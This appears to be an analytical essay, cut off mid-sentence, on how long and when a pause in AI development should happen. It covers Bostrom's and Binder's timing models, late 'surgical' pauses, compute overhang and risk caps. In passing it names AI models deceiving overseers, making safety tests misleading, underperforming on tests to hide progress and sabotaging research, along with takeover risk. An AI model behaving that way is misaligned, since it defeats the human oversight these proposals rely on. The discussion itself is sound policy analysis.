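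AIs might also become dangerous before they can speed up safety research much, which at least one critic considers the most likely case. The reply is that models' programming and mathematics skills have so far improved faster than their behaviour has worsened. This trend is encouraging, but tests of alignment are still poor, and even the person who cites it says the picture isn't completely clear.

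### A few more years or a new science?

People disagree about how long a slowdown needs to be largely because they disagree about whether current methods can work at all. Optimists think ordinary machine-learning research could prevent the most serious misalignment, in which AIs deliberately make safety tests misleading. People could then trust those AIs to help with the remaining safety problems.

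Pessimists know of no route to alignment that consists mostly of such research. One argues that anyone who knows of one should write it down and ask funders to pay every capable machine-learning researcher to start on it immediately. Pessimists also expect any AI clever enough to do the hardest safety research to be too dangerous to trust with it.

The optimists have some support from the behaviour of current models, and the pessimists from the July breakout. Neither is decisive, because the two sides mainly disagree about AIs more capable than any studied so far.

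The disagreement over how long a pause should last is smaller than the proposed lengths make it look. MIRI's researchers accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for decades because five years might not be enough. Some of their critics agree that decades might be necessary and object only to the claim that decades are definitely necessary.

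The two sides still value particular years very differently.

| View | The second year | The twentieth year |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods need a few more years | Very valuable, and could complete the work | Worth little to research, which would probably have finished |
| Current methods can produce honest AIs, which then have to find a robust solution | Very valuable if it helps to produce those AIs | A reserve in case the AIs haven't found a solution |
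| Alignment needs a new science | Worth little unless many more years follow | Possibly among the most valuable |

Someone unsure which side is right could give weight to both. Suppose there is a 60% chance that current methods will work, with success equally likely in each of the first five years. The other 40% is the chance that alignment needs a new science, which is equally likely to arrive in any year from the 16th to the 35th. The second year then adds 12 percentage points to the chance of success, the tenth adds nothing and the twentieth adds two. For someone certain that a new science is needed, the second year adds nothing and the twentieth adds five points.

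Those figures assume the pause lasts through the year in question. If it had a 70% chance of lasting through its second year and a 10% chance of lasting through its twentieth, then in the 60–40 case, judged from the start of the pause, the second year would be worth 8.4 points and the twentieth 0.2. For the person certain that a new science is needed, the second year would still be worth nothing and the twentieth only half a point.

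## When does another year of waiting cost more than it gains?

Waiting makes sense as long as a year's research removes more danger than the year adds. About 170,000 people die every day, and humanity remains exposed to threats, such as nuclear war, that a well-aligned superintelligence might end. Two formal models of this tradeoff use almost the same equation, but the best wait can be four times as long in one as in the other because they include different losses.

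In both models, people choose when to launch superintelligence, and the launch either goes well or kills everyone. The waits are the number of years by which the launch is delayed, so a pause followed by rapid catch-up would have to last longer to have the same effect.

### Binder's rule

Binder's minimal model (2021) assumes that humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI, and that a successful launch of superintelligence ends that risk for good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom summarizes the result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), writing that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals this background risk.

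The proportional rate is the increase in the chance of a good launch from another year's research, divided by the current chance. If the chance is 80% now and another year would raise it to 82%, the rate is 2.5%. Waiting is then worthwhile if other dangers have a 1% chance of ending humanity that year, but not if they have a 5% chance.

The rule comes from multiplying two probabilities. Humanity survives until year *t* with probability e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the hazard rate, and a launch in that year goes well with probability *P(t)*. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is therefore e^(−*λt*) × *P(t)*, which is highest when *P*′(*t*) ÷ *P(t)* = *λ*.

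To turn the rule into a length of time, suppose research reduces the risk of a launch at a continuous rate *r*, so that a starting risk of *p* falls to *p* × e^(−*rt*) after *t* years. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches *λ* ÷ (*λ* + *r*). If *r* is 10% a year and *λ* is 0.1%, that risk is about 1%, and researchers starting from 50% would need 39 years to reach it.

### Bostrom's choice between now and never

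Binder's model ignores the people who die of ordinary causes during those 39 years. Bostrom's paper, by contrast, counts only people now alive. He assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He also assumes that if the launch goes well, new medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average.

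He first compares launching immediately with never launching. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. That is more than the 40 years expected without a launch whenever *x* is below 97%.

The threshold is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, Bostrom's threshold would be 33%. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doubts that everyone would get the new medicine. If one person in ten got it and everyone else still had 40 years left, the threshold would be 77% by Bostrom's formula, and if only one in a hundred got it, 25%.

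### The best time to launch

Launching later is usually possible, so Bostrom adds safety research to the model. In this version, the risk from launching falls by a fixed proportion each year, while people die at a rate of 2.5% a year.

A simplified version leaves out the value of the years people live before the launch and considers only the chance that a person now alive survives both the wait and the launch. This is Binder's equation with a person's yearly risk of death, *m*, in place of humanity's risk of extinction, so the best time to launch is when the risk from launching has fallen to *m* ÷ (*m* + *r*).

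If 2.5% of people die each year (*m*) and a year of research removes 10% of the remaining risk (*r*), the gain and loss from waiting another year are equal at a risk of 20%. At a risk of 50%, the year removes about five percentage points of risk, but the 2.5% of people who die lose a 50% chance of a good outcome, a loss of 1.25 points averaged over everyone. At a risk of 20%, the gain and the loss are both two points, because those who die lose an 80% chance.

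If the launch risk starts at 50%, it takes ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 0.1 = 9.2 years to fall to 20%. Waiting until then raises a person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from 50% to 64%. After a 30-year wait, the launch risk would be only 2.5%, but more than half of the people alive at the start would already have died. A person's chance of surviving both would then be 46%, lower than the 50% from launching immediately.

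The table shows how the best wait changes with the speed of research, for a starting risk of 50%.

| Rate at which risk falls (*r*) | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 71% | None |
| 5% a year | 33% | 8.1 years |
| 10% a year | 20% | 9.2 years |
| 50% a year | 4.8% | 4.7 years |
| 100% a year | 2.4% | 3.0 years |

If the starting risk is 50%, the longest wait worth making is about 9.3 years, when research removes about 8.5% of the remaining risk each year. The best wait is shorter if research is slower or faster than that. At 1% a year, the first year removes only half a point of risk, while the deaths during that year are as bad as 1.25 points, so people do best to launch immediately. At 50% a year, the risk falls below 5% within five years, and there is little left to gain by waiting longer.

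Bostrom's full version also includes the years before launch, which lengthens the 9.2-year wait by less than four months. His waits differ slightly from those above because his tables use the percentage by which risk falls each year instead of a continuous rate. A 50% annual fall equals a continuous rate of 69%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
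| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The figure of 31.4 years corrects an apparent typing error that a commenter found in the published table, which repeats 14.3 there. Bostrom concludes that long waits are best only if the starting risk is very high and research is neither very fast nor very slow. In versions of his model where research speeds up once the dangerous system exists, or where tests reveal how risky it is, the best wait is often between a few months and a few years.

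Greenblatt's estimates give a rough idea of what the real values might be. If the risk fell steadily from the 75% of his Plan E to the 7% of his Plan A over ten extra years, *r* would be about 24% a year, and the simplified formula would give a wait of 8.7 years. Time alone would probably reduce the risk more slowly. If *r* were 10% a year, starting from the same 75% risk, the wait would be about 13 years.

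### Research that pays off only at the end

The formulas assume that risk falls smoothly, but threshold research reduces risk only once it is finished. Suppose the risk stays at 50% until researchers finish a theory after eight years, and then drops to zero. In each of the first seven years, people die while the risk stays the same, so someone who looked only one year ahead would launch immediately. But waiting all eight years gives a person now alive an 82% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 50% for an immediate launch.

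At Bostrom's death rate, people would do better to wait up to 28 years for such a theory. Even a one-in-four chance of the theory working would be just enough to justify the eight-year wait, if people launched anyway when it failed.

Asking whether one more year would do more good than harm can therefore give a misleading answer. For research of this kind, governments would have to compare whole plans, accounting for the chance that a pause collapses in its seventh year.

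### What discounting, better lives and caution do to the answer

Bostrom tests three changes to his assumptions, which the table adds one at a time for a starting risk of 50%. The waiting times are his figures, and the thresholds in the second column follow from his formulas.

| Assumption added | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below | Best wait if risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
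|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: all years of life count equally | 97% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 44% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after a good launch is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| People are moderately averse to risk | 61% | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting has a large effect because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth as much as 33 years lived now, while the 40 years people would have anyway are worth 18. A good launch then makes a life less than twice as valuable, instead of 35 times as valuable.

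If life also becomes better after the launch, every year of waiting postpones that improvement, so the best wait is shorter. With research at 10% a year, making life ten times as good instead of twice as good cuts the best wait from 6.7 years to 4.1. No improvement could cut it below about 3.6 years, because people still have to survive the launch to enjoy anything. Better lives can also reverse the effect of discounting. If life becomes twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 6.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

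Risk aversion lengthens the wait further. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately, even though it wouldn't change their life expectancy. Bostrom models this by assuming that each extra year adds less value to a long life than to a short one, by an amount consistent with studies of people's health preferences.

These choices hardly matter if research is fast, since the wait stays between three and four years. If research is slow, they can change the wait from zero to 29 years.

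The best wait also varies from person to person. In the simplified model with *r* at 10%, someone with ten years left to live should want an immediate launch at a risk of 50%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 12.5 years. Bostrom adds that poor or unhappy people have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off would mean launching sooner. He rejects the objection that a person who has lived for 70 years has had a full life and would gain little from living longer, because much of what makes old age unattractive is illness and loneliness, which a good launch might cure.

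If ordinary medical progress halved the death rate, the best wait in the simplified model would rise from 9.2 years to 15. Bostrom accepts that treatments for ageing could justify much longer waits, and he tests some cases in which death rates fall sharply. One critic objects that he never estimates how likely such treatments are without superintelligence. The objection is fair because the main tables assume that death rates stay constant until superintelligence is launched.

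### Whose interests count?

Most of the criticism concerns Bostrom's moral premise, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, sums up the basic idea in the slogan that an outcome can only be better than another if it is better for someone. Bostrom applies it by considering only the interests of people who already exist. Extinction is then bad because it kills them, not because it prevents future generations.

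Such a view can still give strong reasons to prevent extinction. *How important is population ethics* (2014) compares saving 100 million people from malaria with averting a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. With seven billion people alive, a 10% chance of the war means 700 million expected deaths, so even someone who ignored future generations should choose to avert that risk. Ethical views differ more on AI because some existing people would also die as a result of waiting to make it safer.

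Critics commenting on the forum version say the conclusion is built into the premise. If only people now alive matter, and only superintelligence can save them from dying, a huge gamble looks attractive. One critic argues that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Others point out that living people also care about their children and humanity's survival, which a count of years lived leaves out.

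Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct on its own. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, so its implications are worth working out separately. In the paper, he also expects the effects of love for relatives to roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

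Commenters disagree about whether most people care much about the distant future. One sees little sign of such concern in falling birth rates or political debate, and cites a survey in which people who were simply asked about human extinction did not consider it uniquely bad. Another thinks almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive still led a happy life.

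The answer changes a great deal if people care even a little about future generations. A commenter recalculated Bostrom's waits for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy to benefit those who come later. With a starting risk of 20% that falls 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%. People would still expect to live another 1,008 years, down from 1,120. Every wait in Bostrom's basic table grows by at least four years in the commenter's results. This is strong evidence that the short waits depend on giving future generations no weight.

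A second objection starts from a footnote where Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter points out that, on this reading, killing 97% of people to give the other 3% another 1,400 years would have exactly the same effect on average life expectancy as taking a 97% risk that everyone dies. Most people would find the killing monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the survivors of the killing could have descendants.

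Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. His later models include some factors the first omits, such as risk aversion. He added that killing people may be worse than allowing a technology to develop, even if the consequences are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

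The first reply is reasonable, although his own table of thresholds is titled "Acceptable AI-risk". The reply also limits what his other tables can show. If a longer expected life does not make a risk acceptable, the wait that maximises expected life may end while the risk is still unacceptable. With a starting risk of 50% that falls 10% a year, that wait ends with almost a one-in-five chance that everyone dies. The distinction between killing and allowing is a weak defence for whoever launches the system, because they would be imposing that risk on everyone else.

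Following the model would not postpone the launch forever, even if the average person always has 40 years left. Each year's research reduces the risk, while the risk at which to launch stays the same, so people who repeat the calculation after a year will get a shorter wait. Another commenter suspects that the launch would never come, arguing that the calculation would give the same wait every year.

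A more serious omission is outcomes worse than death. Several critics fear that a few people could use superintelligence to dominate everyone else permanently. If every failed launch made lives as bad as a successful one would make them good, the risk at which it is best to launch would fall from 20% to 10% in the simplified model with *r* at 10%. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait would grow from 9.2 years to 16.

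### Counting future generations

In a 2003 paper on what is lost by delaying technology, Bostrom himself used a very different ethics, one that counts everyone who might ever live. He showed that under this ethics even very long delays can in theory be best, provided they lower existential risk. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a century's delay would use up a ten-millionth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one chance in ten million. The people who died during that century would still matter, but far more people would live after them.

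Other dangers limit how long such a delay should be, since humanity could also go extinct while it waits. In Binder's model, with *r* at 10% and a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 62 years if those dangers have a 0.01% chance of ending humanity each year, 39 years if the chance is 0.1%, and 17 years if it is 1%. If there were no other dangers, humanity should keep waiting for as long as research reduced the risk.

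*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* offers a simpler rule. Delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined, and to increase it otherwise. This rule leaves out how fast safety research progresses. If the research achieved nothing, delay would leave the risk from AI unchanged, however large it was, and add more exposure to other dangers.

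The other dangers may also grow during a pause, for example if synthetic biology makes pandemics easier to cause. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction from them jumped from 0.1% to 1% after 20 years. By then, research would have reduced the risk of a launch from 50% to about 7%. Under Binder's rule, a 1% hazard justifies launching once that risk falls to 9%, so humanity should stop waiting immediately instead of continuing for another 19 years. Governments that want a long pause therefore have another reason to make wars and pandemics less likely. Bostrom similarly argued in the discussion of his paper that if people and civilisation were both safe from other threats, even someone who cared only about people alive today should favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

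The best wait for people now alive is currently much shorter than the best wait for humanity. The table compares the two groups' chances of surviving both the wait and the launch, assuming a starting risk of 50%, *r* of 10% and a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes.

| Wait | Average person now alive | Humanity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 9 years | 64% | 79% |
| 20 years | 57% | 91% |
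| 39 years | 37% | 95% |

If the wait grew from nine years to 20, people now alive would lose seven percentage points and humanity would gain 12. If it grew from 20 years to 39, people now alive would lose another 20 points and humanity would gain only four.

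## Is a year gained late in AI development worth more than a year gained early?

"Late" here means once AI can do most AI research, or nearly can, and "early" means any time before that. A late year is probably worth more to researchers who learn by experiment, because they can study systems close to the dangerous ones and use those systems to help with the research. But a late year may be harder to secure, and some work has to be ready before it begins. The simplest models of how long to wait leave out any difference in research value between early and late years, because they assume that research removes the same share of the remaining risk every year.

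### The surgical pause

The organisers of the 2023 debate that Alexander summarizes in *Pause For Thought* could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Some participants preferred a "surgical pause" that would start just before dangerous AI arrives and end just before the nearest rival catches up. They favoured a late start because alignment researchers learn more from more advanced models. A leading company could carry out such a pause alone by using up its lead.

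*Beliefs and state of mind into 2025* (2025) suggests that companies should not pause until at least one of them has a system that makes AI research about ten times as productive, and that they should then try to stay at that stage for as long as possible. It argues that alignment work before then runs into diminishing returns from human intelligence. The researcher Tom Davidson has similarly tended to think of pauses as limited in number and best used when they achieve the most.

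One guess is that a pause would be about ten times as useful once AI can help substantially with safety research. If that is right and only one pause is possible, waiting for a late year is better than taking an early one as long as the chance of getting the late year is above 10%. If a late year is worth only twice as much, the chance has to be above 50%.

### Did alignment research fail without strong models?

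Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, argued that alignment research had already gone badly when it lacked strong models. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they mostly worked on theory. According to Alexander, Belrose thinks this work was worse than useless because it left the field with misleading ideas that still confuse researchers. On this view, a pause would recreate those conditions by confining researchers to models they could already control fairly well.

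Belrose's main example was Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Daniel Filan replied that the book got some things right and described something like the direction alignment research later took. After a long argument, Alexander concluded that a few of Bostrom's practical guesses had been right but most now seemed outdated.

Other participants doubted that experiments on strong models are as informative as Belrose believed. She took the good behaviour of language models as a sign that alignment was going well. They answered that a model might say nice things to the people who have power over it while having different goals. This problem would be worse in a late pause, because more capable systems would be better at hiding such goals.

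The history is weak evidence about what theory can achieve, because few people worked on alignment before 2020 and progress may have been slow partly for that reason. It is better evidence that researchers need something realistic to study, though they may not need the most advanced system possible. A pause in 2026 would leave them with far better models than GPT-4, and Amodei thinks today's models could keep them busy for years.

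### A burst of progress when the system arrives

Bostrom builds the advantage of late years into a more detailed version of his model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He separates the time before a system capable of superintelligence exists from any delay between then and its launch. In the model, safety research is moderately productive at first, speeds up sharply when the system arrives and then slows down as the easier problems run out.

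| Period | Length | Fall in risk, as a yearly rate | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 0–20 years | 5% or 10% | Study earlier systems and develop theory |
| First burst | 3.6 months | 70% | Test and adjust the real system |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | Continue with help from advanced AI |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% | Work on harder problems |
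| Long tail | No limit | 2% | Do fundamental research or design new systems |

Suppose the system exists today, launching it has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and the remaining risk falls by 5% a year during the slower period. The risk falls to 35% after the first 3.6 months, 26% after another year and 20% after five more years. The first 3.6 months therefore remove about as much risk as the following six years.

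The next table gives Bostrom's results for the best pauses after the system arrives, in the scenarios where early research reduces risk by 5% a year. The results include the discounting, better lives and risk aversion from his earlier models. The starting risk is the risk of launching today.

| Time until the system exists | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
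| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Three answers recur because Bostrom chose periods that end after 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. Research suddenly becomes less productive at the end of each period, so those are often the best times to stop waiting. If the burst lasted three years, many of the pauses would be longer. The table supports a pause just after the system arrives, but it doesn't establish that 1.3 years is the right length.

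Waiting late in development can also be more dangerous than waiting early, because near-superintelligent systems might make wars or new bioweapons more likely even if nobody fully launches them. If their arrival doubled people's yearly risk of death, the best pause for a system that exists today and carries an 80% risk would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6.

### Speeding up in order to pause later

Bostrom also considers cases where people can develop the system sooner. In many of these, the best approach is to hurry through the early period and then pause, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The table shows the best launch dates if the system would otherwise be ten years away and early research reduces risk by 5% a year.

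| Starting risk | Best launch date if nobody can speed up | Best launch date if people can speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.3 years from now | 1.3 years from now |
| 50% | 11.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 11.3 years | 7.2 years |
| 95% | 11.3 years | 10 years |

If the starting risk is 50%, launching after 11.3 years would carry a risk of about 16%, while skipping the ten early years and pausing for only 1.3 would carry a risk of 26%. The shorter wait is still better in Bostrom's model, because more than a fifth of the people now alive would die during the extra ten years. Someone who gave much weight to future generations would probably choose the longer wait.

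The result also depends on assuming that the burst would be just as productive if nobody had prepared for it, which favours late years. In reality, researchers would need tests, monitoring tools and experienced staff when the system arrived, and they would have had ten fewer years to develop them.

Under the simplified formula, a person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 72% if people skip the early years and 64% if they don't. But if the lack of preparation made research half as fast during the 1.3-year pause, the risk at launch would be 36% and the chance of surviving both would fall to 62%, slightly worse than if people hadn't skipped the early years.

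### The case for early years

People may not recognise the right moment for a late pause. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree AI has fully automated coding, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones. A government that had planned to act then may also have changed its mind. Supporters of the surgical pause answer that companies should be very conservative about both the danger and their lead, which means starting the pause earlier and ending it sooner than in the ideal plan.

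A late pause may also be too short for long theoretical projects. AI might shorten them, but perhaps not in the subjects that matter most. One critic of waiting expects AI to remain worse at philosophy and long-term strategy, which offer little training data and slow feedback. AI might even hold these subjects back by producing bad ideas that sound convincing. But philosophy needs no laboratory, so a capable AI might speed it up more than experimental science.

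International agreements take years to build. The AI Futures Project notes that the United States and China would have to agree on auditors and develop equipment to detect cheating by a government. If they had to stop AI development without preparation, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. Governments could prepare without slowing AI development, but a year gained early would give them another year to do it. If an agreement takes three years to prepare and dangerous AI is two years away, that extra year could make a late pause possible.

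The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that people who intend to pause have a reason to do it before AI makes biological attacks easier.

People also disagree about whether an early pause would use up the chance of a later one. One reply to Davidson is that an early pause would create precedents and institutions that make the next one easier. Researchers could also use the early pause to make AIs better at philosophy and strategy, so the AIs would be more helpful in the later one. Davidson accepts that a pause today might make a future one more likely, but worries that it would make one less likely if people saw nothing useful come of it. Bostrom lists the same danger among the ways a pause could backfire.

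An early pause's effect on the chance of a late pause could matter more than the research done during the early pause. Suppose a late pause of one year is worth ten early years and has a 20% chance. If a one-year early pause raised that chance to 35%, the increase would be worth 1.5 early years, more than the early pause itself. If the early pause looked pointless and cut the chance to 5%, the loss would be 1.5 early years, again more than the early pause was worth.

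The AI Futures Project is confident that governments should slow AI aggressively from roughly the point when it fully automates coding. Its members' median forecasts place that point between 2027 and 2030. Some members think starting now would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or slightly good.

### A steady slowdown instead of a timed pause

Under one 2026 proposal, AI development would slow as soon as possible and stay slow until superintelligence, so nobody would have to choose between an early and a late slowdown. The amount of progress companies made in 2025 would take five to ten years.

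Because this limit applies to progress itself, it would add the most time when AI would otherwise advance fastest. If companies at full speed would make four times 2025's progress in the last year before superintelligence, that progress would instead take 20 to 40 years. Researchers could also deal with new problems as they appeared, whereas a pause holds AI at one level.

Critics reply that choosing the right speed is as hard as choosing the right moment to pause, and that governments could enforce a pause more easily than a speed limit. To enforce a speed limit, governments would have to measure progress, which companies could try to disguise by making models do badly on tests. If a pause showed that researchers needed stronger models, governments could end it and then let development proceed slowly.

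Another commenter suggests advancing in steps, with a halt at each level until scientists broadly agree that they understand the most powerful models. Carlsmith would also apply restraint at every new level, adjusting it to the current danger, and thinks it is a mistake to imagine one pause that solves alignment, after which the race resumes. Restraint at every level could add time both early and late, but it would have to last throughout.

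### How compute overhang reduces the years bought

How much lost time companies can make up after a pause depends on what keeps improving during it. Alexander writes that a six-month stop to large training runs would slow algorithm research very slightly and would not slow hardware progress.

Suppose hardware and algorithms each contribute half of AI progress, and companies can use everything they have accumulated immediately after a four-year pause.

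| What continues during the pause | Progress waiting at the end | Years bought |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and algorithm research | 4 years' worth | 0 |
| Chip production only | 2 years' worth | 2 |
| Algorithm research only | 2 years' worth | 2 |
| Neither | None | 4 |

Real pauses would probably gain somewhat more time than this. Companies would need time to train new models after the restart, and algorithm research would slow down without large models to test ideas on. Some investors might also stop paying for chips, but there would still be a reason to buy them if the pause let companies keep selling access to existing models.

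A long pause can create a very large overhang. The computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same budget would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause.

Governments would find it harder to stop algorithm research than chip production, because researchers don't need a factory. This limits how long governments can delay AI by restricting compute alone. In 2023, Alexander entered extreme compute restrictions into an online forecasting tool whose starting forecast was a singularity in 2040, and the latest date he could get was 2070. The 2040 forecast now looks late, so the 30-year delay is only a rough indication of what such restrictions could do.

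An overhang also changes how much of researchers' time comes early and how much comes late. Suppose dangerous AI is three years away, and researchers will have nearly dangerous systems to study only in the last of those years. If governments pause AI development now for two years and progress then runs at twice its normal speed, dangerous AI arrives after three and a half years, six months later than it would have. Researchers now have three years before nearly dangerous systems appear instead of two, but only six months to study those systems instead of a year. The pause has added an early year and removed half a late one, which makes things worse if a late year is worth more than twice as much as an early one.

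Governments could reduce this problem by stopping chip production and algorithm research too, or by raising the limits gradually after the pause. Belrose expected a gradual restart to be difficult, because political pressure to lift a pause quickly would grow as countries outside it caught up. The AI Futures Project thinks overhang matters more for international agreements than for domestic rules, because agreements can last much longer and so leave more computing power unused.

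### Where different rules add time

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project modelled how two rules would affect different stages of takeoff. The first rule fixes compute shares, letting companies use at most 5% of their compute to make models more capable. The project assumes that the rule starts when AI fully automates coding, and that the required safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Under fixed shares like these, most of the extra time comes at relatively low capability levels.

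Suppose takeoff has three stages, which last 12, four and two months at full speed. A rule that halves the speed of all three adds 12 months to the first stage but only two to the last. The AI Futures Project calls this "the opposite of what we want", because both the danger and the usefulness of AI researchers are greatest near the end.

The second rule makes companies wait nine months before using a new model for AI research. Compared with fixed compute shares, it allows faster progress at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. If a model's contribution to research doubles every 18 months, a nine-month-old model contributes about 71% as much as the newest, but if the contribution doubles every three months, it contributes only an eighth as much. In practice, the rule would slow progress before the contribution doubled that quickly.

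The lag has little effect unless takeoff is fast, so people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might accept it. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or align its successor to itself.

Extra time at lower levels still has some value, because rivals have less to steal or copy while companies improve their security. Starting the compute shares before AI automates coding would move the gains even earlier, adding more time before that milestone than during takeoff.

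### Which research needs which years?

| Kind of work | More useful extra year | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures that appear only in very capable systems | Late | Researchers cannot observe them earlier |
| Safety research by AIs | Late | More capable AIs can do more of it |
| Tests and monitoring tools for the final systems | Early | They have to be ready when those systems arrive |
| Equipment and procedures for checking a treaty | Early | A late international pause may depend on them |
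| Theory that people develop without strong models | Either, if both are equally certain | Each adds a year to the time before AI becomes dangerous |

An extra early year also helps with recruitment and training, because new researchers take time to become useful. But the benefit is small if takeoff is short. In a field that grows by 25% a year, an extra early year provides about 25% more people for the late period, while an extra late year would double the length of a late period that lasts only one year. If people and time are interchangeable, the early year is better only when the late period already lasts more than about four years.

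A theorist who needs ten years gains as much from a year added at the end of AI development as from one added now, although long theoretical projects are often the main argument for pausing early. An early year may be easier to get, however, so the theorist should choose a certain early year over a late one that might never come. Someone who needs to test the final system would have nothing to test in an early year, so they should gamble on the late one if it is valuable enough.

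## How do the conditions for ending a pause change its length and its value?

The condition for ending a pause can change its value without changing its average length. Suppose a safety project is equally likely to need two, six or ten years. A pause that ends after six years gives researchers time to finish in two of the three cases. A pause that ends when the project succeeds also lasts six years on average, but the researchers finish in all three.

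This comparison assumes that people can tell when the project has succeeded and that the pause lasts until then. The condition would lose most of its advantage over the fixed date if governments abandoned either kind of pause at a constant hazard rate of 20% a year. Researchers would then have a 37% chance of finishing under the condition, compared with 32% under the fixed date.

The table compares five kinds of exit condition.

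| What ends the pause | What people know in advance | Who bears the uncertainty | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | The length | Everyone exposed to the AI that follows, because nobody knows how safe it will be | Researchers haven't finished, or finished years ago |
| A safety test | The evidence required | Companies and everyone who would benefit from AI, who wait as long as it takes | A dangerous model passes, or no model can |
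| A cap on assessed risk | The risk allowed per month | The same people, because the delay depends on how well research goes | Assessors misjudge the risk, or rivals catch up first |
| Scientific and public consent | Who has to agree | The same people, because the delay also depends on opinion | People never agree, or agree without good evidence |
| A rival catching up | Roughly how large the lead is | Everyone exposed to the AI that follows | The lead is too short for the research |

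In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive. It needs no new regulator, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it expires when a competitor catches up. But its length doesn't depend on how much safety research remains. If the case for more precautions were very clear, the competitor might agree to stop too, which would extend the pause.

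Consent is harder to predict because scientists and the public could disagree. If each had an independent 50% chance of agreeing within ten years, the chance that both would agree by then would be 25%.

### A cap on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project's best guess at an ideal rule is a monthly limit on the existential risk each company may create, for example 1%. A company that reached the limit would have to slow down or stop improving its models until safety research made further progress less dangerous.

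Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a stated future period. The government would use a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company. The assessors would have to estimate risk in advance because it would be too late to learn from an irreversible failure after it happened.

The AI Futures Project uses the 1% monthly cap for each company in an example where an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that the cap could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each create a 1% risk every month, the total risk over 18 months is about 42%. If the slowdown stretched takeoff to 30 months and they kept using their full allowance, the total would be 60%, so a monthly cap limits the total risk only if something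 also limits the number of months.

The project calls the 1% limit "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The limit is loose partly because it reflects what the United States might achieve alone, and the government could relax it further if China sped up. Rivals would then partly determine how long the slowdown lasted, even though the rule is written only in terms of risk.

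### The minimum time a risk ceiling requires

A government might want to promise both that monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that AI capabilities will arrive by a deadline. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when it could keep both promises. In Gan's model, a company divides its growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers.

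The company creates danger both by operating its current model and by advancing to a stronger one. The danger from operating a model grows with every month of use. The danger from advancing depends on how far capabilities move, however long that takes. During a pause, the company stops advancing but still operates its current model. If it only slows down, it makes the same advances but operates each model for longer.

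Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces both dangers. The hazard rate of catastrophe is

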